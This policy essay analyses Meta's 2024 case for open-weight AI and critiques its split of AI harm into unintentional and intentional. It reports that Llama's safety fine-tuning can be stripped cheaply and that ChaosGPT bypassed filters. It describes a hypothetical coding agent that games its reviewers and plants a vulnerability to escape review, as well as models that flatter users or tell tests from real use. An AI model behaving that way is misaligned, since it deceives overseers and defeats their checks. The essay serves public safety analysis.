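# Meta's distinction between unintentional and intentional harm in its case for open-weight AI

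## What did Meta claim about unintentional and intentional harm?

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of language models that anyone could download. The same day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Much of the letter explains why freely available models suit software developers and why giving them away suits Meta. In a later part on safety, Zuckerberg divides the harm that AI can do into unintentional and intentional harm, and argues that open models do better on both. He says that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults its makers missed, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power can use open models to hold off people who mean harm. He concludes that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives".

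Lawmakers were deciding at the time whether to limit open-weight releases. In Time, Billy Perrigo named two bills, California's SB 1047 and the federal ENFORCE Act, that would have restricted which systems a company like Meta could open. He saw the letter partly as a political move against such laws.

### What it means to open a model

A language model is software built around a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to any input. To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights step by step until it predicts the next word well. The resulting base model simply continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a usable assistant, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions, write in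 a house style or decline certain requests, and it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training costs. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. They can fine-tune it, use its output to train smaller models, and pass copies on. A licence may forbid some of this, but the developer has no technical means of stopping it.

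Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders use it through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Time explained that closed access lets a company monitor how people use its models and bar bad actors. The company can also change or withdraw the model.

Zuckerberg calls Llama "open source", but the term is contentious. A program's source code is the text that programmers write and edit. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the training data and the code that turns the data into weights, and Meta did not publish the data or the full training code. Meta also restricts Llama through its licence, which bars the uses listed in a separate policy, requires anyone who releases a model derived from Llama to start its name with "Llama", and excludes companies with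 more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta grants them separate terms.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, had already objected to the "open source" label in July 2023 because Meta restricted how people could use Llama 2, the previous generation, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*. In The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*, the initiative's head, Stefano Maffulli, accused Zuckerberg of "bullying the industry". The same article cites OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, as a model whose makers disclose far more. "Open-weight" is a more exact term for what Meta released.

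Developers also build safeguards to prevent harmful use or harmful behaviour. Some are built into the weights by fine-tuning the model on examples of refusal, so that it declines requests such as help with a weapon. Others are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and block some requests or answers. Meta released two such programs, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, with Llama 3.1. A company that runs a closed model can also monitor its use and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

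On a downloaded model, these measures depend on the goodwill of whoever runs it, because that person can leave the filters off and no company monitors the traffic. Refusals are also cheap to remove. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, a group that studies AI risk, said the group's research had shown how to strip the safety fine-tuning from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50. With Llama 3.1, Meta also released the base models, which had never had safety fine-tuning.

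The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. People find wordings that get past the refusals, and OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service. Ladish thought the biggest difference was that OpenAI can shut down a plainly malicious fine-tuned version of its model, while Meta cannot do this with its own models.

### The July 2024 release

Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called the largest "the first frontier-level open source AI model". The industry uses "frontier" for the most capable systems of the moment. All three models could take in 128,000 tokens at once. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the smallest to run comfortably on consumer hardware, and he had earlier run a 70-billion-weight model on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Few people own a machine that can hold the largest,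 so Meta arranged for 25 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to offer Llama 3.1 through their cloud services.

Meta reported that the 405B model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some benchmarks. Mowshowitz pointed out that human raters in Meta's own tests preferred GPT-4o, and he placed Llama slightly behind the leading models. Either way, it was the closest an open-weight model had come to them. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, told reporters that people and companies had already downloaded Llama models 300 million times, according to the NZ Herald.

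Meta had a commercial interest in openness. It earns its money from advertising, so giving Llama away costs it little revenue while pushing down the price of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, called this strategy "commoditizing your complements". Zuckerberg gives another motive in the letter. After years of building apps under Apple's rules, he did not want Meta to depend on another company's platform again.

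### The argument, step by step

Other people sort AI harm by intent too. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same two headings for incidents in a public database, with misuse and attacks on AI systems under the intentional heading and AI failures under the unintentional one. Zuckerberg goes further and claims to know which way openness pushes each kind of harm. Put in order, his passage runs like this:

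1. AI harm is either unintentional or intentional. In the first case a system "may cause harm even when it was not the intent of those running it"; in the second "a bad actor uses an AI model with the goal of causing harm". As definitions these need no evidence. That they cover the whole field is an assertion, and one that critics dispute.

2. Unintentional harm accounts for most of what worries people about AI. Zuckerberg's everyday example is a model that gives bad health advice. His "more futuristic" examples are models that replicate themselves, or that pursue a goal so single-mindedly that humanity suffers for it. Under the same heading he puts the influence of AI on its billions of users and "most of the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity". He gives examples but no survey or count, so the claim about "most" is an assertion.

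3. Open models should be significantly safer against unintentional harm, because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them. The support is an analogy: open-source software, he writes, has historically been more secure for this reason. He adds, as an assertion, that Llama together with safety systems such as Llama Guard will probably be safer than closed models.

4. Anyone judging the harm a model might do should start from what a search engine already provides. Zuckerberg's reason is that developers train models on information that is already on the internet. This is a proposed standard with a short rationale, and he offers no measurement against it. He does describe Meta's practice of testing its models before release, without giving results.

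5. Individuals may at some point use AI to devise entirely new harms. This is a forecast, which he asserts. It is also a concession, since a model that could do this would be offering more than a search engine does.

6. When that happens, larger actors will be able to check smaller ones, provided that all of them have similar models. The support is again an analogy, this time with Meta's own social networks, where the company's stronger AI systems catch less sophisticated attackers. He gives no figures for how well this works.

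7. Closing models would not keep them from a state such as China, and would handicap the United States and its allies. He asserts that adversaries are good at espionage, that stealing a file of weights is fairly easy, and that most technology companies have security too weak to prevent it. He cites no case of such a theft.

Meta concludes that open source AI will be safer than the alternatives and that governments will therefore find it in their interest to support it.

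Zuckerberg cites no study, incident or measurement in the passage, which is normal enough for a chief executive's open letter. Meta did publish test results separately. In its technical report on Llama 3.1, it reported "insignificant uplift" for people attempting cyberattacks or work on chemical and biological weapons, where uplift is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. But that finding covers only one generation of models, from mid-2024. Zuckerberg's thesis is about open AI in general, including the more capable systems he was promising for the following year, and for those he offers only the two analogies and the reasoning around them.

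Zuckerberg states his balance-of-power argument about small bad actors only briefly. If an attacker and a defender run the same model, a defender with more chips can run more copies of it for longer, and so can presumably find and fix weaknesses faster than the attacker can exploit them. Governments and large companies have the most chips. In Zuckerberg's account, openness keeps everyone on "similar generations of models", so no attacker gets a much better model and computing power decides the outcome.

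He does not extend it to China, which has its own chips and engineers. He argues instead that secrecy would fail against hostile states. A world of closed models, he says, would leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the leading systems, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. He sees open and decentralised innovation as America's strength, and wants leading companies to work closely with the government and its allies so that they stay ahead.

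How the pieces add up to the conclusion is less clear than the confident tone suggests. Write *U* for the unintentional harm to expect and *I* for the intentional harm, each under a mostly open or a mostly closed regime. If the two categories leave nothing out, the conclusion says:

*U*(open) + *I*(open) < *U*(closed) + *I*(closed)

Scrutiny is supposed to make unintentional harm lower with open models than with closed ones, *U*(open) < *U*(closed). The balance-of-power argument can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, openness also lowers intentional harm, so total harm is lower. Zuckerberg seems to mean this when he writes that a world with AI "widely deployed" would be better because larger actors could check smaller ones. On the weaker reading, openness leads to somewhat more misuse, but strong defenders keep it within bounds. Openness then lowers total harm only if scrutiny prevents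 more harm than the added misuse causes, and he estimates neither. The claim that unintentional harm covers most concerns doesn't settle this, because it is about the number of concerns rather than the damage each would do, and a single kind of misuse could outweigh many kinds of accident.

The inequality is also only a comparison. It could be true even if open and closed AI both did great damage, so it is not enough to support the heading Zuckerberg gave this part of the letter, "Why Open Source AI Is Good for the World".

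Zuckerberg counts the gravest cases as unintentional harm. He defines harm as unintentional when the people running a model did not intend it, which includes cases where a model copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. His remedy for unintentional harm is scrutiny, so he relies on broadly the same protection against a system that has escaped its operators' control as against a chatbot that gets a dosage wrong. He offers the balance of power as a protection against people who misuse AI, but never says whether he thinks it would also work against the AI itself.

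### First reactions

Time reported that Elon Musk and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey praised the letter. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, recommended it, saying it "nicely covers all the major points and arguments" for an open ecosystem. Ball liked its comparison of AI with Linux, the free operating system that came to run most of the internet's servers. He welcomed the model but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether Zuckerberg was right about where the technology was going. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, found the safety arguments "sound enough today" but was less sure they would hold for future models that could scheme and carry out complex plans. The newsletter Transformer was harsher, criticizing Zuckerberg for speaking of mitigating risks before release without acknowledging how trivial it is to undo the mitigations. Mowshowitz did not object to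 releasing this model, but he had many objections to the letter, which he took as a pledge to keep opening models whatever they could do. He also wrote, mistakenly, that Zuckerberg "does not even mention existential or catastrophic risk"; the letter mentions it briefly under unintentional harm. By July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). In August 2026 he said that Meta would resume releasing some open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026).

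## Do the two categories cover every way AI can cause harm?

Zuckerberg defines unintentional harm by the intentions of those running a system, and intentional harm by the goal of a bad actor. Read literally, these definitions leave gaps. A company that skips safety testing to save money doesn't aim to cause harm, but it knows it is taking a risk, so "unintentional" seems too lenient. Unlike Zuckerberg's definitions, many legal systems recognise steps between wanting a result and having no idea that it might happen, such as foreseeing harm and going ahead anyway, or carelessly failing to foresee it.

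Defining "unintentional" as "not intentional" closes the gaps, because every harm then falls into one category or the other. Even Mowshowitz, who attacks the letter at length, calls the division "in some sense axiomatically true". But the unintentional side then becomes a leftover category, and its harms may need different remedies. Dividing deaths into murders and all other deaths would similarly group heart attacks with car crashes, though nobody would expect to prevent both in the same way.

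Zuckerberg does attach a single remedy to each of his categories, scrutiny to the first and the balance of power to the second. So it matters less whether the two categories are complete than whether the cases inside each one respond to the same remedy. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, use this test openly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group together the pathways to harm that similar measures could address. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

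It is also unclear who counts as "those running" a system. A model may pass from its developer to a company that fine-tunes it, then to another that builds a service on it, and finally to a user, and each may want something different. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user doing something harmful that the developer did not want. Zuckerberg's wording is better in one respect, because it also covers a developer or government that deliberately uses its own system to harm the public.

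His wording also doesn't clearly cover release decisions by companies in Meta's position. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a research team that openly releases an AI system with biological research skills in the hope of saving lives. Someone else could then repurpose it to develop a bioweapon. The attack would be intentional harm, but the decision to release the system has no obvious place in Zuckerberg's scheme, since the team wanted no harm and wasn't running the system when the harm occurred. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss such recklessness under malicious use and consider it potentially as dangerous as malice. They add that if many groups could release such a system, the least cautious group may decide for everyone whether it is released.

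### Eight cases

The table sorts eight cases by Zuckerberg's definitions, with "unintentional" meaning "not intentional". "Scrutiny" means outsiders examining and testing a model, which seems to be how he uses the word.

| Case | Category | Who could prevent it | Does scrutiny of the model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong health advice | Unintentional | The developer, or the company offering the chatbot | Yes. Outsiders can find the error, and the company has reason to fix it |
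| Criminals use a model to write phishing emails | Intentional | Email providers, banks and police; the developer too, if the model is closed | Little. The model is doing what its users want |
| An agent (a system that acts on its own) exceeds its instructions and deletes files | Unintentional | The developer, or whoever decides what the agent may access | Partly. Testers can find the tendency, but they don't control the agent's permissions |
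| A model deceives its operators | Unintentional | The developer, through training; the operators, through monitoring and limits on access | Uncertain. The model may behave well under test |
| A hobbyist deliberately trains a misbehaving persona | Unintentional, unless the hobbyist wants to hurt someone | The hobbyist; a closed provider could also refuse the fine-tuning | Hardly. The hobbyist wants the fault |
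| A firm knowingly skips testing | Unintentional, although the firm knew the risk | The firm's managers, regulators and courts | Partly. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, but cannot make the firm act on the results |
| Many firms cut safety work because their rivals do | Unintentional | Regulators, or the firms acting together | Little. No firm gains by being the only one to stop |
| AI slowly changes how billions of people think and behave | Unintentional | Perhaps regulators and the companies that design the products | A little. The evidence is mostly in the users |

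Seven of the eight cases are unintentional, and scrutiny clearly helps with one of those seven. The cases are meant to test the limits of the definitions, so the count doesn't measure how common each kind of harm is. They do show how wide a range of harms the unintentional category has to cover.

The hobbyist is based on a real user called Mira, who had the first concrete plan for Llama 3.1 405B that Mowshowitz saw. Mira wanted to fine-tune the model into "Sydney", the erratic persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had displayed in early 2023. Mowshowitz remarked drily that an actively misaligned model sounded like "the natural first thing to do". Mira would have succeeded if other people examined the result and reported that it behaved badly. If the model later persuaded a vulnerable user to do something dangerous, the harm would still be unintentional, because Mira wanted an authentic Sydney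 and did not want to hurt anyone.

ChaosGPT is a more extreme example. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed its safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent with instructions to "destroy humanity" and "attain immortality". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over, but it was not nearly capable enough to do more. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the episode as malicious use. A capable version, though, would have pursued its goal at humanity's expense, which is one of Zuckerberg's own examples of unintentional harm, so a bad actor can cause the kind of disaster that he discusses under accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that some people will want to set AI systems free because they think that AI should succeed humanity or that it deserves rights. In their own view, such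 people wouldn't be trying to do harm.

### What Zuckerberg does say about catastrophe

Zuckerberg lists self-replicating models and other catastrophic scenarios under unintentional harm, so Mowshowitz's complaint that the letter never mentions catastrophic risk is wrong as written. That same week, Transformer correctly gave loss of control as its example of the unintentional harm that Zuckerberg expects openness to prevent.

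Mowshowitz makes a stronger point when he adds that Zuckerberg doesn't explain how openness would protect against such scenarios. Zuckerberg names scrutiny as the protection but never describes how it would work on a model that is copying itself.

Zuckerberg's letter names the gravest cases and prescribes scrutiny for them, so its defenders have to show that scrutiny works in those cases. If he had overlooked catastrophe, he could have added a paragraph about it without changing the rest of his argument.

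### A model with aims of its own

The more serious objection is that Zuckerberg treats a model's own aims as one more kind of ordinary error. Shah and colleagues separate the two, dividing risk into four areas: misuse, in which a user sets the system to do harm; misalignment, in which the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend; mistakes, in which it causes harm without knowing; and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and which no change to just one of them would have prevented. The first three differ in who is working against the defenders, which is the user in misuse, the AI itself in misalignment and nobody in mistakes.

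Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" loosely, without requiring the model to have a guilty mind. They classify a harm as misalignment if its cause lies in the model or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted the harm, and as a mistake if the cause lies in surroundings that the model had no information about. In their example, it is a mistake to tell a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't said so. A lending system that marks down applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned, because the cause is inside the system.

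By this test, Zuckerberg's example of bad health advice could be either a mistake or misalignment. A chatbot makes a mistake if it recommends a drug to a patient who never mentioned being allergic to it. If it endorses a patient's favourite quack remedy because its training rewarded agreement, it is misaligned. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's assessment of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time.

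Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment because different measures work against them. Testing and other routine safety engineering are good at catching mistakes because nothing in the system is trying to get past the test, but a misaligned model might be. They imagine an AI system that writes software and earns a reward whenever its human reviewers deploy one of its changes. The developers want good code, but the system learns to get changes accepted, which looks much the same during training. It writes efficient code with weak tests and takes shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. The satisfied developers then give it wider permissions and less oversight, which it uses to insert a vulnerability that lets it deploy later changes without review.

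Nobody running this system wanted that, so under Zuckerberg's definition the harm is unintentional, like the wrong health advice. But the precautions are quite different. Shah and colleagues would first try to train a model that doesn't have such goals. In case that fails, they would also treat the AI like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it decides whether to apply those restrictions.

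This objection has limits. Shah and colleagues define misalignment so broadly that it includes the biased lending system, which outsiders can catch with fairly ordinary tests. They also regard misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so examining a model is enough to judge whether it is misaligned on a particular input. Misuse, mistakes and structural risks, in their view, depend on how people deploy the model. If so, outsiders with access to a model could learn more about misalignment than about some everyday errors. But nobody can test every input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour on the inputs that testers choose is then weaker evidence of how a model will behave on the rest.

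Zuckerberg is not alone in grouping such models with ordinary errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses loss of control under malfunctions, alongside fabricated facts and faulty code. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the Oxford-affiliated researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), describes accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, which would seem to include a model with aims nobody gave it. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give "rogue AIs" a category of their own, separate from accidents in badly run organisations. They call the causes of rogue AI risks "internal" and the causes of organisational accidents "accidental".

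Serious researchers disagree about where misalignment belongs, and Zuckerberg's choice is reasonable. The international experts put reliability and loss of control under one heading, malfunctions, but they avoid his difficulty because they treat the two as separate problems and recommend layering several safeguards. Grouping them does little harm unless someone prescribes one remedy for the whole group.

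### When everyone follows their incentives

Mowshowitz also complains that Zuckerberg traces every harm to either a bad actor or some sort of mistake. He says harm can also arise because everyone responds sensibly to their own incentives. This complaint is overstated as a point about definitions, because nobody intends such harm. It therefore fits under "unintentional", which is what Mowshowitz himself calls it. However, his point does count against the remedy.

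Scrutiny works by bringing a fault to the attention of someone who wants to fix it. Mowshowitz argues that Linux usually has such people, because those who run insecure software mostly hurt themselves. What is safe for the user therefore tends to be safe for everyone else, and there is time to repair a fault after something goes wrong. He doubts that either will be true of more capable AI. A company that profits from running AI in a risky way may knowingly leave a fault unfixed when other people bear most of the damage.

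This can happen even if no one intends harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten firms can each save $5 million by skipping a safety test. Each firm that skips adds $20 million to the expected damage, which all ten share equally. A firm that skips therefore bears only $2 million of the damage it adds and gains $3 million overall, whatever the others do. If all ten skip, each saves $5 million but bears $20 million of damage, leaving it $15 million worse off than if all had run the test. Even if outsiders published these figures, no firm would gain by deciding on its own to run the test. Publicity would help only if it changed the firms' gains or losses, for example by driving away customers or prompting a regulator to step in.

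Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made the general argument five years before the letter. By then, people usually divided AI risk into misuse and accidents, and the two thought this drew attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad next to competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

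An outsider who examined only the vision software could have missed all of this. Someone who inspected the whole car would have found the disabled brake, but Uber's engineers already knew about it and needed a reason to turn it back on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that such reasons usually come from regulation and legal liability, which apply to every competitor at once. They argue that in many situations, better behavior by a single person or company would leave the danger about the same.

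They also describe harms that involve neither accident nor misuse. AI might help a government track another country's missiles and submarines so closely that that country fears losing them in a surprise attack. In a crisis, even a defensive government might then strike first. The AI would have worked as designed, and the fighting might not involve AI at all.

The other classifications all include harm of this broad sort. Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for competitive pressure, the "AI race", and Shah and colleagues have one for structural risks. The international experts use "systemic risks" for the effects of a whole society adopting AI. These include effects on people's ability to think and choose for themselves, which closely resemble what Zuckerberg calls the influence of AI on its billions of users. The experts cite early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking.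 They also report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. Researchers have to study people over time to find such effects, because examining the weights of a chatbot that makes some users lonelier may reveal no fault.

Keeping models closed does not solve any of these problems, because developers of closed models compete too. The international experts note that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. Mowshowitz thinks openness makes matters worse, since nobody can restrain a model that everyone already has. Even if he is wrong, scrutiny does little to change the incentives.

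### A defence of two categories

The best defence of a two-part split is that policymakers can use it. When somebody meant to do harm, the police can pursue that person, and governments can try to keep dangerous tools away from others like them. When nobody did, policymakers can focus on the product and the company that made it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe credit the split with prompting people to work on both problems, and offer their structural perspective as a supplement. Longer lists also have overlaps and gaps, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own four areas. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help smuggle its weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

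A two-part split can also handle negligence better than the word "unintentional" suggests. David Krueger objected to this kind of division in a post on the forum LessWrong called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or some other permanent disaster. One commenter took him to mean that a substantial part of that risk, maybe most of it, comes from negligence, which falls somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, observed in the same discussion that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. On this view, the harm a firm causes by skipping its tests can count as an accident even though the firm is at fault.

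This is a good defence of the split as a way to decide whom to hold responsible, but Zuckerberg uses it for something else. He puts most concerns about AI under unintentional harm and prescribes scrutiny for it. That category was always likely to be the bigger one, because it includes everything nobody intended. Unless scrutiny works on the various harms in it, we can't conclude that openness protects against most of what worries people.

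The two kinds of harm also affect each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current methods of aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to cause great harm. They believe that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. For now, making a model more obedient may reduce unintentional harm while increasing intentional harm, so assessing them separately can mislead.

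Most of the trouble is still on the unintentional side. The harm to expect there, *U*, is itself a sum:

*U* = *E* + *M* + *C*

Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software is a reason to expect less harm from ordinary errors when models are open. It provides much less evidence about harm from models that pursue aims nobody wanted, and hardly any about harm that arises because everyone follows their incentives. Total unintentional harm could still be lower with open models, provided that these other two kinds together don't rise by more than harm from errors falls. Zuckerberg gives no reason to think that they won't, and one system that escaped human control could do more damage than a great many wrong dosages.

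## Does public access to the weights reduce unintentional harm?

Zuckerberg takes his remedy for unintentional harm from open-source software. Programmers who defend open source often quote a line from Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Raymond meant that if enough people test a program and read its code, almost any fault will be obvious to one of them. According to Raymond, Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem usually isn't the one who understands it.

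Understanding a fault protects people only once someone corrects it and the people who run the program install the correction. Applied to AI, Zuckerberg's claim therefore has four steps: outsiders find a flaw in a model, trace its cause, make a fix, and get the fix into the copies people are using. Published weights help much more with some of these steps than with others.

### The record in software

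Zuckerberg writes that open-source software has historically been more secure, but the research is less clear. Guido Schryen, in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), compared published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used open and closed programs. He found no sign that openness itself determined how severe the vulnerabilities were or how well they were patched. Patching depended more on the policies of each program's makers. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, had argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under idealised conditions. If he is right, any advantage depends on the specifics of each case.

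The best-known counterexample to Linus's law is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web uses to encrypt its traffic. In March 2012 OpenSSL's developers released a version that didn't check the other computer's claim about how much data it had sent. If an attacker overstated the amount, the server would make up the difference from its own memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but two years passed before researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently noticed the flaw. OpenSSL had a tiny team and very little money, and many companies relied on it without checking the code themselves.

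The developers then fixed the flaw quickly, adding the missing check in a few lines of code and releasing the repair on the day they announced the flaw. Some websites were slow to install it. Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), found that about 3% of the popular secure websites they scanned were still vulnerable almost two months later.

Openness has also helped people find flaws in software. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression program. Most Linux systems had not yet installed the affected version. Freund wasn't one of the program's maintainers, and he would have found the cause much harder to work out if the program had been closed.

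Letting many people inspect software helps when some of them actually do. Llama probably gets this scrutiny, since it is popular and researchers use it constantly. It is harder to say whether those researchers can find a hidden flaw in a model, as Freund did in a program.

### Finding a flaw

Anyone who has the weights can test a model as much as their hardware allows, and no company can cut off their access. A hospital can try the model on real patient records without sending them to anyone else. Their copy also stays the same, so another researcher can repeat the test months later. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, may limit the number of questions, forbid certain tests or change the model from one week to the next.

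But ordinary errors show up in a model's answers, and outsiders can get answers from a closed model too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) put about 200 requests each to a range of open and closed models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Overall, the models declined requests for specialised advice least often, 47% of the time, compared with about 95% for requests involving violent crime. Specialised advice covers medical, legal and financial questions, so it includes Zuckerberg's own example of bad health advice. A low refusal rate isn't an error rate, because many of the answers may have been good, but testers can use it to decide where to look for errors, and they don't need the weights to measure it.

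The developer of a closed model also has records of its users' conversations, which outsiders lack. A fault that appears once in a million conversations may never turn up in a researcher's test, but the developer can search those records for it. Meta gets no such records from copies of its models that other people run.

Faults of this kind are common in language models because their behaviour varies so much with context. An ordinary program normally does the same thing each time it is given the same input, whereas a model's output is usually partly random. A model may also answer a question well in one phrasing and badly in another, or badly only after an hour of conversation. More testers will cover more of these situations, but nowhere near all of them.

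### Tracing the cause

Access to the weights makes the most difference in finding the cause of a model's errors. Researchers can record the model's internal values as it produces an answer, alter some of them, and see whether an error goes away. Because Meta also published the base models, researchers can check whether a flaw was already there or was introduced by fine-tuning. Users of a hosted service usually see only the model's text output. Much of the outside research on Llama depends on access to the weights, including alignment work that used the 405B model.

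Weights still can't be read the way code can. A programmer could point to the faulty lines in OpenSSL, but none of Llama's 405 billion weights means "recommend this drug", and a piece of knowledge usually depends on a great many weights at once. Researchers can often narrow down where in a model an error arises without being able to explain why the model learned it.

Outsiders would need the training data to find out where a model learned a harmful error. Suppose Llama keeps recommending a useless treatment. It may have learned this from thousands of web pages, or from a few careless examples written for fine-tuning. The second explanation is plausible, because Meta's technical report on Llama 3 says that the safety examples it bought from outside vendors were prone to errors, particularly where its policies were subtle. Outsiders can't look through those examples to find the ones responsible.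 They can do this much more easily with OLMo, whose makers publish their data.

A second obstacle is that releasing Llama's weights lets outsiders examine only one part of a product built on it. A company that builds a medical app on Llama will probably write its own instructions for the model, and may fine-tune it again on its own records. It doesn't have to publish the instructions or the fine-tuned weights. If the app gives dangerous advice, its users may be unable to tell whether Meta or the company is at fault, and neither has an obvious reason to admit fault.

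### Making a fix

Anyone who has the weights and understands a flaw can try to remove it with further training. Customers of a closed service can write better instructions, add their own filter or, where the developer sells it, pay for fine-tuning, but only the developer can make deeper changes.

Outsiders have used this freedom to retrain Meta's own safety software. The Llama Guard 3 filter is a language model with 8 billion weights, which Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested it on harmful requests that a model had answered instead of refusing, where a filter matters most. Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of them. After the researchers retrained it on harmful examples, it caught 99%, but it also flagged 38% of harmless requests that used indirect wording, up from almost none. Adding harmless examples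 to the training data reduced that figure to about 1%, and the filter still caught roughly 90% of the harmful requests.

This is a strong example of Zuckerberg's idea. Outsiders found a serious weakness in a safety tool and repaired much of it without asking Meta. On 24 outside benchmarks, the best-balanced version still caught only 48% of harmful material, up from 30%. Its false alarms rose from 1.6% to 13.3% on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

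Side effects like these are typical. The OpenSSL developers could add a check and leave the rest of the program alone, but fine-tuning adjusts many numbers that each also affect behaviour nobody wanted to change, so every fix needs fresh testing. Fixes are also hard to combine. Programmers can usually merge two corrections to different parts of a program, but two teams that have fine-tuned separate copies of Llama can't be sure that merging them will keep both improvements.

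### Getting people to adopt it

Linux has a main version, and Torvalds and other maintainers decide which corrections go into it. Companies that distribute Linux then pass the corrections on to their users, often automatically. Chris McKay, in *The Illusion of Open Source AI*, a rebuttal published the day after Zuckerberg's letter, pointed out that Llama has nothing similar. There were thousands of modified copies and no streamlined way to get their improvements back into the original. Meta could read about a fix and use it in its next model. The retrained Llama Guard protects only those who download it.

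Closed developers have the advantage at this step. McKay noted that when Google's Gemini began producing embarrassing images, Google was able to pull the feature. Google had to change only the copies it ran itself, whereas Meta cannot alter or recall copies of its models that other people have downloaded.

Zuckerberg presents it as a selling point that no provider can change a Llama model without the user's consent. He writes that organisations don't want closed providers to be able to "change their model". A business that has spent months testing its product on one version has good reason to want this control, but it also means that nobody can repair the model without the user's consent.

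New versions also aren't always better. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often open models refuse harmless tasks when told to take on the persona of a particular social group. Such refusals fell substantially in later Llama models and also declined in Alibaba's Qwen. They rose in Google's Gemma, where the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 refused 13% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive. A user satisfied with the first Gemma could reasonably have kept it. Meta made the improvement in Llama through new releases, and the study doesn't show whether outside criticism contributed.

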